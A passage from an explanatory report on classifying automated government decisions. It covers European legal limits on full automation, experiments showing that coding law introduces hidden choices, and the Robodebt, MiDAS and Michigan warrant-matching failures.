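A more cautious design automates only the factual or objective parts of a discretionary decision, which is one of the possible uses of automation listed by the Attorney-General's Department. For a late claim, the program could report that the claim arrived 12 days after the deadline with a hospital letter attached, and leave the decision to an official.

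### How Germany and Finland limit full automation

Germany and Finland both write the distinction into their general law on administrative procedure, but word it differently. Section 35a of the German act, which took effect in 2017, allows fully automatic decisions only where they have a legal basis and involve no discretion or margin of assessment. *Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) reports only a few practical examples of such decisions, namely broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration.

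A margin of assessment exists only where the courts leave the authority the last word on whether a condition is met. Many evaluative terms don't create one, because a court can fully review the authority's answer and replace it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". An official has to weigh interests to apply that term, but once the condition is met the outcome follows, so there is no discretion or margin in the German sense. Some scholars argue that section 35a should exclude such terms too, although its legislative history doesn't support that view. A program that satisfies section 35a may therefore still apply an evaluative test.

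Even where the law grants discretion, the facts of a case sometimes leave only one lawful outcome, which German lawyers call a reduction of discretion to zero. An automated decision may then be lawful, but this is of limited help because someone has to recognise that the facts have this effect. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer treat internal rules that bind an authority's own discretion as a borderline case.

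Scholars generally regard a fully automatic decision without the legal basis required by section 35a as unlawful but not void. If the decision also needed discretion or a margin of assessment, it may be void.

Anyone classifying a German system should first check which code applies. Tax and social benefits have their own procedural codes, which allow full automation unless an official has reason to handle the individual case. The invented benefit would probably come under the social code, so section 35a would not govern it. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the restriction on discretion and requires authorities to check their decision-making algorithms regularly.

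The latest reform of the procedure act left section 35a unchanged. The Bundestag passed the amendments on 21 May 2026, according to a federal government progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026). The committee version from the day before, in the *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), changes the rules on electronic communication, early public participation and deemed approvals, but not section 35a. Further changes may follow, because the industry association Bitkom reports that the federal modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated decisions.

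Finland's rule is closer to classification by step. Under section 53e of its Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, 2003), an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For the invented benefit, an official could decide whether the claimant is living as a couple and record the answer, and the program could then compute and issue the award without further review. The person must be told that a computer decided and, unless the decision simply grants what they asked for, must be able to demand a correction free of charge. As a rule, a computer may not decide the request for correction.

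These provisions took effect on 1 May 2023, and the transition period ended on 31 October 2024, according to Finnish Customs. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) reports that the Finnish rules allow only rule-based systems to decide alone, though learned models may assist officials. The transport agency Traficom says an official takes over whenever a matter needs further investigation or a case-by-case assessment.

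The Finnish test depends on someone classifying matters honestly. Mäntylä and colleagues report researchers' concern that authorities have room to decide which cases need individual consideration, and that it is not always easy to tell whether a legal phrase contains discretion. The pension insurer Varma relies on its own assessment that its automated decisions don't need individual consideration. It may well be right, but an outsider can check this only if Varma publishes a list of steps and provisions.

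Both countries' limits apply only to decisions that a computer makes alone. At the Finnish registration authority, PRH, a system drafts some decisions and an officer verifies and finalises them. PRH says this is not automated decision-making under the Finnish act. Canada's directive could cover this arrangement as a form of decision support.

### Plain rules with unclear edges

The procedure assumes that some criteria are fixed. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt this in a 1958 article, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he called this feature of rules "open texture" and explained that legislators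 can't anticipate every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined.

Even the age limit of 18 has unclear cases. A person born on 29 February has no 29 February in the year they turn 18, because 18 years after a leap year is never a leap year. Unless the law says whether the birthday then falls on 28 February or 1 March, the programmer has to choose. "Income" has many more unclear cases. Wages are income, but a loan from a parent who doesn't expect the money back might not be.

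Hart argued that rules work because people can apply them to most cases without fresh judgement, even if every rule has unclear edges. Hard cases don't make the easy ones hard, so an exclusion for calculations can still exclude some steps. The numbers for the age limit support this. About one person in 1,461 is born on 29 February, and the choice of which day counts as their birthday moves their eligibility by a single day, worth about 20 at 600 a month.

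Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. A working army truck that veterans want to mount in the park as a war memorial is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to keep it out. Fuller's point applies more strongly to "income" than to age. Back pay that corrects an employer's mistake is certainly income, but counting it all in one month may defeat the purpose of a monthly test.

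In practice, fixed criteria and evaluative tests differ in how often they are hard to apply. Officials could go years without an unclear case under the age limit, but they have to weigh evidence even in ordinary cases to decide whether people are "living as a couple". A department that is unsure which kind of rule it has can give the same 100 past files to two officials separately and count the disagreements. One or two would suggest a fixed criterion with a few odd cases, and 20 would suggest an evaluative test. Agreement between officials is not conclusive, since experiments have found that programmers coding the same law can produce different results.

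An unclear boundary between categories does less harm if the program can detect the unclear cases and stop. Under German tax law, a return goes to an official if the risk management system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer uses a special section of the form to ask for a person to look at it. A benefit program could refer unusual income to an official in similar ways. If it can't, it still has to put the parent's loan into one category or the other, which is more than applying a fixed criterion.

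### The invented benefit, step by step

The table assumes that the invented Act sets a claim period and gives the department a general power to investigate.

| Step | Source in the Act | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the claim arrive in time? | Claim period | Fixed criterion |
| 2. If it was late, was there a good reason? | "For good reason" | Evaluative test |
| 3. If there was, will the department accept the claim? | "May accept" | Discretion |
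| 4. Is the claimant 18 or over? | Age limit | Fixed criterion |
| 5. Do the claim and the address record belong to the same person? | None | No legal source |
| 6. Is the claimant living as a couple? | Household condition | Evaluative test |
| 7. What is the claimant's monthly income? | Income rule | Fixed criterion, with unclear edges |
| 8. How much is the award? | Formula | Fixed criterion |
| 9. Should staff check the claimant for fraud? | Power to investigate, with no criteria for choosing claims | Discretion; the points table has no legal source |

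A claimant earns 1,500 and has shared a flat with a friend for eight months. At step 5, the program matches the claimant to an address record and finds a second adult there. At step 6, a line of code treats any two adults who have shared an address for six months as a couple, so the program refuses the claim. It never reaches the formula, which would have produced 400, so an auditor who tested only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

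If the department gives steps 2, 3 and 6 to an official, the program no longer decides about lateness or relationships. The Canadian directive would still cover the whole system, because the record match at step 5 and the fraud profile at step 9 assist judgement. To rely on the exclusion, the department would have to run steps 1, 4, 7 and 8 as a separate system that takes the official's findings as inputs and sends unusual income to a person. The directive would still cover the matching and fraud software.

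## Finding the choices added when law is written as code

A department that has listed its steps can safely treat the ones marked as fixed criteria, such as the age limit and the award formula, as calculations only if the program adds nothing to the law when it applies them. Several studies have found that a clear rule does not always have one correct program, although lawyers and programmers often assume it does.

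### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested the assumption on speed limits. They gave 52 programmers a route's speed limits and the speed readings from an hour-long commute, taken from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius. Each programmer worked alone on a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task.

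Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit, although everyone used the same data. Suppose, for example, that a sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends ten minutes above the limit, in three separate stretches. A program that treats each reading as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that treats each stretch as an offence issues three, and one that ignores small excesses may issue none. All three programs compare the speed with the limit correctly, but they differ in when one offence ends and another begins, and in how much speeding they tolerate. Police officers with speed guns rarely had to decide what counted as a separate offence, and they let most small excesses go.

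The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes a choice between enforcing the letter of the law by punishing every violation and enforcing its intent by tolerating minor ones. Some of the spread therefore came from the different instructions, not from 52 people interpreting the same text differently. The experiment does show how much the instructions have to specify, since "Enforce the speed limit" alone could result in anything from no tickets to hundreds.

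The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. The researchers warned against leaving such details to outside contractors, because someone with authority to make rules should decide them.

### Two readings of a driver's week

Sometimes the text of a law permits two answers. Under an EU regulation, a lorry driver may drive for nine hours a day, or up to ten hours "not more than twice during the week". Software checks the driving records made by a device called a tachograph. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines how a programmer would code this rule.

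The regulation defines a week as the period from the start of Monday to the end of Sunday. It defines daily driving time as all the driving between one rest period and the next, so a "day" can run past midnight. A shift that starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning is therefore one day's driving that falls in two weeks. Guintchev and colleagues point out that this driving can count towards either week.

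Suppose a driver works ten-hour shifts on Tuesday, on Thursday, overnight from Sunday to Monday, and on the following Wednesday. If the overnight shift counts towards the week in which it began, the first week has three long shifts and the driver has broken the law. If it counts towards the week in which it ended, each week has two and the driver has complied. A programmer makes this choice by assigning shifts to weeks by start time or end time, perhaps without realising that the choice can determine whether a driver is fined.

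The same paper describes a much less important gap, involving leap seconds. If timekeepers removed the last second of a Sunday, that Sunday would never reach 24.00, and a program that applied the rule literally might keep the week open for another seven days. Nobody would defend that reading, so the programmer only has to avoid a bug. The overnight shift has two defensible readings, and Guintchev and colleagues ask who is entitled to choose between them and how the public would find out about the choice.

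### Replacing a rule that a machine can't apply

A rule can also give an exact definition of something that is hard for a machine to measure. In baseball, a pitch that the batter doesn't swing at is a strike if the ball passes through the strike zone. The rulebook defines this zone as a three-dimensional space above home plate. Its top is midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and its bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured as the batter prepares to swing.

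*Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies Major League Baseball's seven years of work on a camera system to apply this definition. Deciding which zone to enforce was harder than tracking the ball, which the system did with a median error of 0.17 inches, according to league officials. The league settled on a flat plane above the middle of the plate, from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. For a 72-inch-tall batter, that is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground.

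The league had a different reason for each change:

- **Height instead of stance.** The tracking system had no measuring point between the hip and the shoulder, and the league doubted that stance data would be reliable.
- **The percentages.** The league tried tops between 51% and 56% of height, a range of 3.6 inches for this batter, which is more than the width of a baseball. It watched how each setting affected strikeouts and walks, because fans wanted more action.
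- **A flat plane instead of a box.** A curveball that clips the edge of the box is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires rarely call it one. The flat plane brought the machine closer to the umpires.

Only the first of these reasons was technical. The other two were decisions about what kind of game the league wanted.

Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This works for a sports league, which can change its own rules, but a benefits department can't amend its Act by writing software, and a court can still compare the program with the statute. The baseball case still suggests checking a specification for quantities that the law never mentions, such as standing height or the six months at a shared address that stood in for "living as a couple".

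### Mistakes and choices

Programs also depart from the law because programmers misread it. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave 15 teams up to five hours to turn an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student, for a total of 19 computer scientists and six law students.

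The extract lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. They include debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans, unless repaying the loans would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so this part of the law is clear. Only two of the 15 tools applied it correctly. Some ended once a user reported child support, so the user never learned whether they would still owe a student loan. Several teams thought that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text meant.

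The two correct tools came from one of the nine pairs of computer scientists and one of the six mixed teams. This sample is too small to show that legal training makes no difference, but it does show that adding a lawyer is not enough to ensure a correct tool. The law students mostly explained the statute correctly in conversation, but the outlines and flowcharts they wrote for their partners often left out what to do about a person with several kinds of debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the successful mixed team, the law student kept returning to the cases, asked how the code worked, and eventually wrote the instructions as "if" and "else" statements.

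The clear part of the statute had one answer, and the teams that built the 13 faulty tools missed it. Their mistakes were calculation errors, which testing should catch, and don't show that this part of the law requires judgement.

"Undue hardship" is an evaluative test, and US courts use two competing standards for it. None of the nine computer science teams noticed the ambiguity. Six asked users to decide whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, but five wrote a stricter test than the courts apply. Several law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, because a program can compare an income with a fixed amount. Courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. Legal training helped the teams see that the law called for judgement,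 but most still replaced that judgement with something easier to code and less favourable to debtors.

The teams were also too confident. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official result, while none of the law students would. The participants were students working for an afternoon, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to well-funded projects with long timelines. A tax agency should make far fewer plain errors, but it could still miss an ambiguity if nobody is looking for one.

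### Language models and rules written as code

Language models can also make mistakes when translating law into code. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to turn four English legal statements into a formal language. Three of the results ran and looked correct but contained the wrong rule. Two of those three imposed a duty on the wrong people, although in one of them the comments GPT-4 wrote in the code gave the correct result.

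The test is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the test covered only four statements, none of them a benefit rule. It is still a useful warning that code can run and look right while applying the wrong law. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but they can't remove a gap in the law. Even a perfect translator would have to assign the driver's overnight shift to one week or the other. A good model could help by listing the possible readings for an official to choose from.

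Another approach, often called rules as code, is to write the rule in a form that a computer can process from the start. Guintchev and colleagues write the driving rule this way in Gallina, a formal language that lets people prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Their two-line version applies to a list of one week's daily driving times and requires that no entry exceed ten hours and at most two exceed nine.

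This is precise, but it starts from a list that already belongs to one week. Someone still has to write the definition that assigns the overnight shift to a week. Formal language makes that missing definition harder to overlook. A proof can show that the program matches the specification, but not that the specification matches what the legislature intended. For classification, it matters who adopted the coded rule, because a choice adopted by the legislature is part of the law, while one made by a contractor implementing an English text is still the contractor's.

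### Where choices usually enter

The table shows where an auditor should look, with examples from the invented benefit. The order-of-operations example assumes that the Act also ignores 10% of income for pension saving and 100 for travel to work.

| Place | Question for the programmer | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | On which day must the claimant meet a condition? | A first month's payment of 0, 300 or 600 (worked out below) |
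| Periods | How does pay of 350 a week become a monthly income? | Averaged over the year, the award is 393.33; counted by payday, it is 440 in a month with four paydays and 300 in a month with five |
| Rounding | Does an award of 399.60 go up or down? | 400 or 399 |
| Order of operations | On an income of 1,500, does the 10% or the 100 come off first? | 500 if the 10% comes off first, 496 if the 100 does |
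| Missing data | What if the employer hasn't reported this month's pay? | 600 if the program assumes zero; 400 if it reuses last month's 1,500; nothing yet if it waits |
| Defaults | What if the claimant leaves the question about a partner blank? | The full award if blank means "no"; a refusal if blank means "yes" |

Over a year with 52 paydays, both ways of handling weekly pay give this claimant 4,720. But under the payday method, the award drops by 140 in some months even though the rent stays the same. A similar problem with paydays led to litigation over universal credit in Britain.

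Choices about missing data and defaults are the easiest to overlook because a program can apply a rule that nobody chose. In some software, an empty number field becomes zero. If the specification doesn't mention empty fields, the department may treat missing income as zero only because that is the programming language's default.

### A claimant who turns 18 after claiming

A 17-year-old claimant with no income applies on 1 June and turns 18 on 16 June. The program decides the claim on 26 June. The Act requires a claimant to be 18 or over but doesn't specify on which day.

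| When the program tests age | Result | Payment for June |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of the claim | Refused | 0 |
| On each day of the month | Awarded from 16 June | 300 |
| On the day of the decision, with payment backdated to the claim | Awarded from 1 June | 600 |

In the middle row, the claimant gets half of 600, for 15 of June's 30 days. The program works out the claimant's age correctly in every row.

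Testing her age on the day of the decision is the hardest version to defend. It pays the claimant for 15 days when she was 17, and it makes the result depend on how fast the office works, since the office would have refused her if it had decided on 10 June. The other two versions are reasonable. A lawyer could argue that a "claimant" has to be 18 when she claims, and that she can apply again. Another could reply that the limit exists to keep out people under 18, and that she is 18 from 16 June.

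The department should first check whether another provision settles which date applies, such as a section on when entitlement begins or a general statute on interpretation. If one does, the age check is a calculation, and a program that uses a different date has a bug. If none does, the programmer has chosen between two lawful readings. The choice affects only people whose birthday falls between claim and decision.

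### Discretion moves to the designers

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift in a 2002 article, *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. Street-level officials, such as caseworkers and police officers, deal with the public directly and have some freedom in how they apply the rules. Computers first turned many of them into screen-level officials, who enter facts into set forms. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles ordinary cases from start to finish. The article's examples are Dutch student grants and traffic fines.

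Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in such an organisation moves to the people who design the system, including the programmers and the lawyers and policy staff who convert legislation into decision rules. This raises a constitutional problem, because the usual checks on officials were built around individual decisions. A claimant can appeal against a caseworker's decision, but may never learn that someone chose a date for the age test years earlier.

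Speed enforcement is a simple example. An officer who lets a driver off for going slightly too fast exercises discretion in one case. Wang and colleagues note that many speed cameras fine only drivers who are at least several miles an hour over the limit, so whoever sets that threshold makes the same decision for every driver. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that designers have to make every decision about context in advance, which leaves less room to soften a harsh result when it occurs.

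The bankruptcy experiment shows that designers may not know they have this power. The nine teams that missed the ambiguity in "undue hardship" could not have listed it among their choices, so asking designers what they decided is not enough. A department can have two programmers code the same provision separately and run both programs on the same 1,000 past cases. Every difference between the results points to a mistake or a choice. The method misses any question that both programmers answer the same way, so a lawyer should also read the rules they wrote.

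### Officials also disagree

One objection is that human officials are no more consistent, even with clear rules. Henricks and Ortiz found in *The Irrelevance of Innocence* that more than one in eight parking tickets written in Chicago over six years were for times when the restrictions didn't apply. Goncalves and Mello (2022) found in *Should the Punishment Fit the Crime?* that highway patrol officers differ in how readily they impose harsh fines. *Man vs. Machine* compares speeding tickets from police officers and automated cameras in Lafayette, Louisiana. A ticketed driver was significantly more likely to be Black or a woman when the ticket came from an officer than when it came from a camera.

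Hartzog and colleagues are wary of automation but accept that consistent decisions can reduce biased enforcement. This is good evidence against assuming that officials would do better than software. A program can be the fairer option even if someone had to choose a questionable date or threshold to build it.

The objection that officials are inconsistent bears on whether to automate. An oversight rule for automated judgement applies if the system contains a judgement, and a programmer's choice is still a judgement when officials are inconsistent. Disagreement between officials can also reveal an unclear rule. If one office pays claimants from their 18th birthday and another refuses them, an adviser or a tribunal may notice. If a program refuses them all, there is no such difference to notice, and everyone gets the same answer until someone changes the code.

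### When a coding choice counts as judgement

If every choice in the code counted as judgement, no system would qualify for the exclusion, because every program has to round numbers and handle empty fields. The oversight rules compared earlier don't define how large a choice must be to count. A workable test is to treat a coding choice as judgement if the law leaves more than one defensible answer and a different answer would change whether someone qualifies or faces a penalty, or would change what they receive by more than a trivial amount.

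The number of people a coding choice affects is a poor guide to whether it is a judgement. Suppose the department reruns 10,000 past claims with each version of the code. A different rounding rule changes 6,000 awards, none by more than 1 a month. A different date for the age test changes only 40 claims, but it turns some refusals into awards and changes the first payment by up to 600. The choice of date is a judgement, even though it affects far fewer people than the choice of rounding rule, which is not.

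The order of deductions is a closer case because it makes a difference of 4 a month. The department could reasonably record and publish this choice without treating it as a judgement if it were considered alone. But five choices of that size, all resolved against the claimant, would cost the claimant 20 a month, or 240 a year, so the department should also test their combined effect.

A department that finds a significant choice can ask whoever has the power to make regulations to settle it. Once the regulations specify that age counts from the birthday, the law supplies the answer and the step is a calculation again. An entry in the staff manual would not have this effect. Until the regulations change, the program can refer to an official the 40 claims in which a birthday falls between claim and decision.

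## Checking how the facts are established

Even a correctly coded formula produces a wrong award if it receives the wrong facts. The Attorney-General's Department cites a program that calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation as an example of a simple rule-based system. Anyone who looked only at the formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme might have described the scheme as a simple rule-based system too.

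### How Robodebt worked out income

The Australian government used Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court judgment on a class action over the scheme, explains that the law had applied its income tests fortnight by fortnight since July 2010. A person with irregular work could therefore qualify for a different amount each fortnight, and recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight. The tax office also had a record of each person's pay, but as a total for a longer period.

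The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme compared the two figures:

1. Take the person's employment income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it equally among the fortnights of that year.
3. For each fortnight on benefit, work out how far this average exceeds the income that the person reported.
4. Invite the person to show that they had not under-reported.
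5. If they fail to show this, demand repayment of the benefit attributed to the difference.

The division and subtraction are arithmetic. The judgement lay in treating the average as the person's actual income for a particular fortnight.

### The same tax record for two different people

Suppose a person earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit with no earnings. They correctly report an income of zero each time. The benefit rules ignore the first 100 of income in a fortnight and reduce the payment by 50% of the rest. (These figures are invented, and the full payment is more than 450.) The averaging method gives:

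- average income: 26,000 ÷ 26 = 1,000 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: 0.50 × (1,000 − 100) = 450 a fortnight
- supposed debt: 450 × 13 = 5,850

This person owes nothing, because they had no income in any fortnight on benefit and were entitled to the full payment.

A second person earns 1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims the benefit for the last 13 fortnights and reports no earnings. The tax total is again 26,000 and the method again produces a debt of 5,850, but this person owes it. Both tax records are accurate, so the department could not tell the two people apart by improving its arithmetic. It would need evidence of when each person earned the money.

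Averaging works for people with steady wages, which many people on benefits don't have. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

### Who had to prove what

Australia was matching tax data with benefit records long before Robodebt. According to the OAIC, the programme started as a pilot in 2001 and formally began in 2004, to identify people whose cases needed administrative or investigative action. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report, reproduced by Barnold Law (2023), staff each year reviewed about 20,000 of the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the discrepancy,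 the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these checks.

Under Robodebt, the department could raise a debt from tax data that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. In an automatic letter, it asked the recipient to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they sent nothing, or not enough, the program treated their income as earned evenly, and the department demanded repayment in a second letter. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

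Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* argues that this reversed the burden of proof, and points out that the department had the power to compel production of the missing documents. The criticism is persuasive, because the department left the search to people without that power and treated their failure as proof against them.

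### Why the debts were unlawful

By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions had rejected averaged tax data as a basis for a debt about 29 times. The government kept averaging and did not appeal to a court to settle the question. In November 2019, in a test case called *Amato*, it consented to a declaration that a debt was invalid because the evidence before the decision-maker could not show that the person owed the money.

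The declarations Murphy made in 2021 cover only debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount each fortnight. An official who has the person's contract for a fixed salary might still be able to average lawfully. But deciding whether the contract was good evidence of steady earnings would be a judgement.

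The government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars (A$) against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It withdrew the debts, promised refunds and paid a further A$112 million, including legal costs, under the 2021 settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

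People who should have examined the averaging did not always know about it. The Royal Commission found that the 2015 proposal to Cabinet left out both the averaging and the Department of Social Services' advice that it was unlawful. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services during work on the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. Someone who checks a classification should therefore ask for the data specification, including the period each income field covers, rather than rely on the department's description of the system.

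### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which concern automated decisions in general. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where departments automate decisions, people should have a clear path to review. Departments should disclose the automation on their websites, explain it in plain language, and make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability of automated decisions. The government agreed to consider both, and a bill followed in 2026.

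Access to the business rules would probably have helped most with Robodebt. An outside lawyer who saw an instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have compared it with a law that refers to fortnightly income. Recipients could already seek review, but the scheme continued even after about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging. To address this, under Recommendation 20.1 the benefits agency would identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues and bring them to senior officials' attention.

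In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms since Robodebt protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

### MiDAS and the inference of fraud

Robodebt used one income figure in place of another, whereas the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) treated mismatches and unanswered questions as evidence of intent to defraud. MiDAS cost $47 million and began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency had been under financial pressure since the 2008 crisis, and it owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

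MiDAS looked for mismatches between a claimant's information and other records, and the agency sent the claimant questions about them. If the claimant didn't answer, the system could find that they had committed fraud. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch can show that two figures differ but not why. A claimant who mistakenly enters take-home pay where the form asks for pay before tax may have to repay some money, but hasn't committed fraud. An unanswered letter is even weaker evidence of fraud, because the claimant may have moved house. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports that the agency also used MiDAS to look back six years, to claims from as early as 2007. Many of these claimants would have had little reason to expect a letter.

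The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong. The state confirmed more than 20,000 false findings. If they all came from that review, the review covered roughly 21,500 cases, or 40% of the total, so it would be unsafe to apply the 93% rate to the rest.

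The state auditor's separate figure is easy to confuse with this one. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, and describes this as a 92% error rate. People with a good case have more reason to appeal, so appeal results don't give a reliable error rate for all findings. The auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which prevented people from appealing in time.

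One federal lawsuit ended in a settlement, and a lawyer for the claimants expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed. Another group sued in state court in 2015 over the seizure of pay and tax refunds without due process (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*). In 2019 the state's Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). In July 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million that October, after it had stopped deciding fraud cases automatically.

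### A warrant is not proof of flight

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) is a US federal programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Federal law excludes anyone who is "fleeing to avoid prosecution" or custody for a felony (a serious crime) and whom the authorities are actively seeking. Michigan compared its list of recipients with a police database of outstanding felony warrants, and its software automatically closed the case of anyone who matched.

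A warrant shows that a court has authorised an arrest, but the person may not know about it. In the federal appeals court judgment *Barry v. Lyon*, Daughtrey (2016) agreed with the trial court that fleeing involves intent, which a warrant alone doesn't prove. One of the claimants, Kenneth Anderson, needed oxygen 24 hours a day and could not walk unaided. Police had questioned Anderson in 2009 about a nephew's drugs but made no arrest. Anderson learned of a warrant from a caseworker after the state had refused an application for food assistance.

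Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability, was wrongly named in a warrant because his brother, when arrested about 25 years earlier, had given police Walter's name. In January 2013 a judge ordered the state to restore Barry's benefits, but in May a state employee found the warrant again and the agency issued another termination notice. More accurate police records would have protected Barry, but even an accurate warrant would not have shown that Anderson was fleeing.

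The program followed Michigan's statute, which disqualified anyone subject to arrest under an outstanding felony warrant and provided for the automatic comparison. An auditor who matched this step to the state provision would have marked it as a fixed criterion. But federal law prohibits states from adding eligibility conditions to SNAP, so the court held the state rule invalid. A check of the inputs therefore has to cover every law that governs the benefit, including any that overrides the one the programmers used.

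A law can validly make a particular record the test for a fact. A federal rule from 2015 gives states a choice of two tests for deciding whether a person is fleeing. Under the first, there must be a felony warrant, the person must know about it or have reason to expect it, they must have done something to avoid arrest, and the police must be actively seeking them. Under the second, a law enforcement officer must present a felony warrant specifically for escape or flight. Officials have much less to weigh under the second test, because the rule specifies which warrants count.

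The court also found that Michigan's notices violated due process. They mentioned only a "criminal justice disqualification", and staff had instructions not to tell recipients that the state had listed them as fugitives, so recipients had no way to know what they had to disprove. The ACLU of Michigan, which represented the claimants, estimates in *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* that about 20,000 people were eligible for help as a result of the case and that the state owed $60 million in past benefits.

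### Is the input the fact that the law names?

A *proxy* is a fact that a system uses in place of the one the law names. Every input comes from some record, so using a record does not by itself make an input a proxy. A practical test is whether the legal fact could still be false if the record were perfectly accurate.

| Fact the law names | What the system uses | Could the fact be false if the record is accurate? |
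|---|---|---|
| Income in a particular fortnight | A total for the year | Yes, the person may have earned it in other fortnights |
| Intention to deceive | A mismatch and no reply | Yes, the person may have made a mistake and missed the letter |
| Fleeing from prosecution | An outstanding warrant | Yes, the person may not know about it |
| Living as a couple | A shared address | Yes, they may be flatmates |
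| Being 18 or over | A registered date of birth | No |

If the answer is yes, someone has decided that the record is good enough evidence, and that decision is a judgement unless a valid law has already made it. If the answer is no, the remaining risk is that the record is wrong or belongs to someone else. Testing and a way to correct records can deal with wrong records, but matching people across databases may involve judgement.

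### Who loses when information is missing?

How the facts are established can reasonably differ between a new claim and a debt. A department can ask a new claimant for proof of income and hold the claim until it arrives. Murphy considers it fundamental that a debt to the government have a proper legal basis before the government asserts it.

An auditor can ask how many adverse findings rely on a person's failure to reply. If a program raises 1,000 debts and 700 of the people never reply, the department has assumed the facts in those 700 cases unless it obtained evidence from another source.

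### Does a mismatch start an inquiry or settle it?

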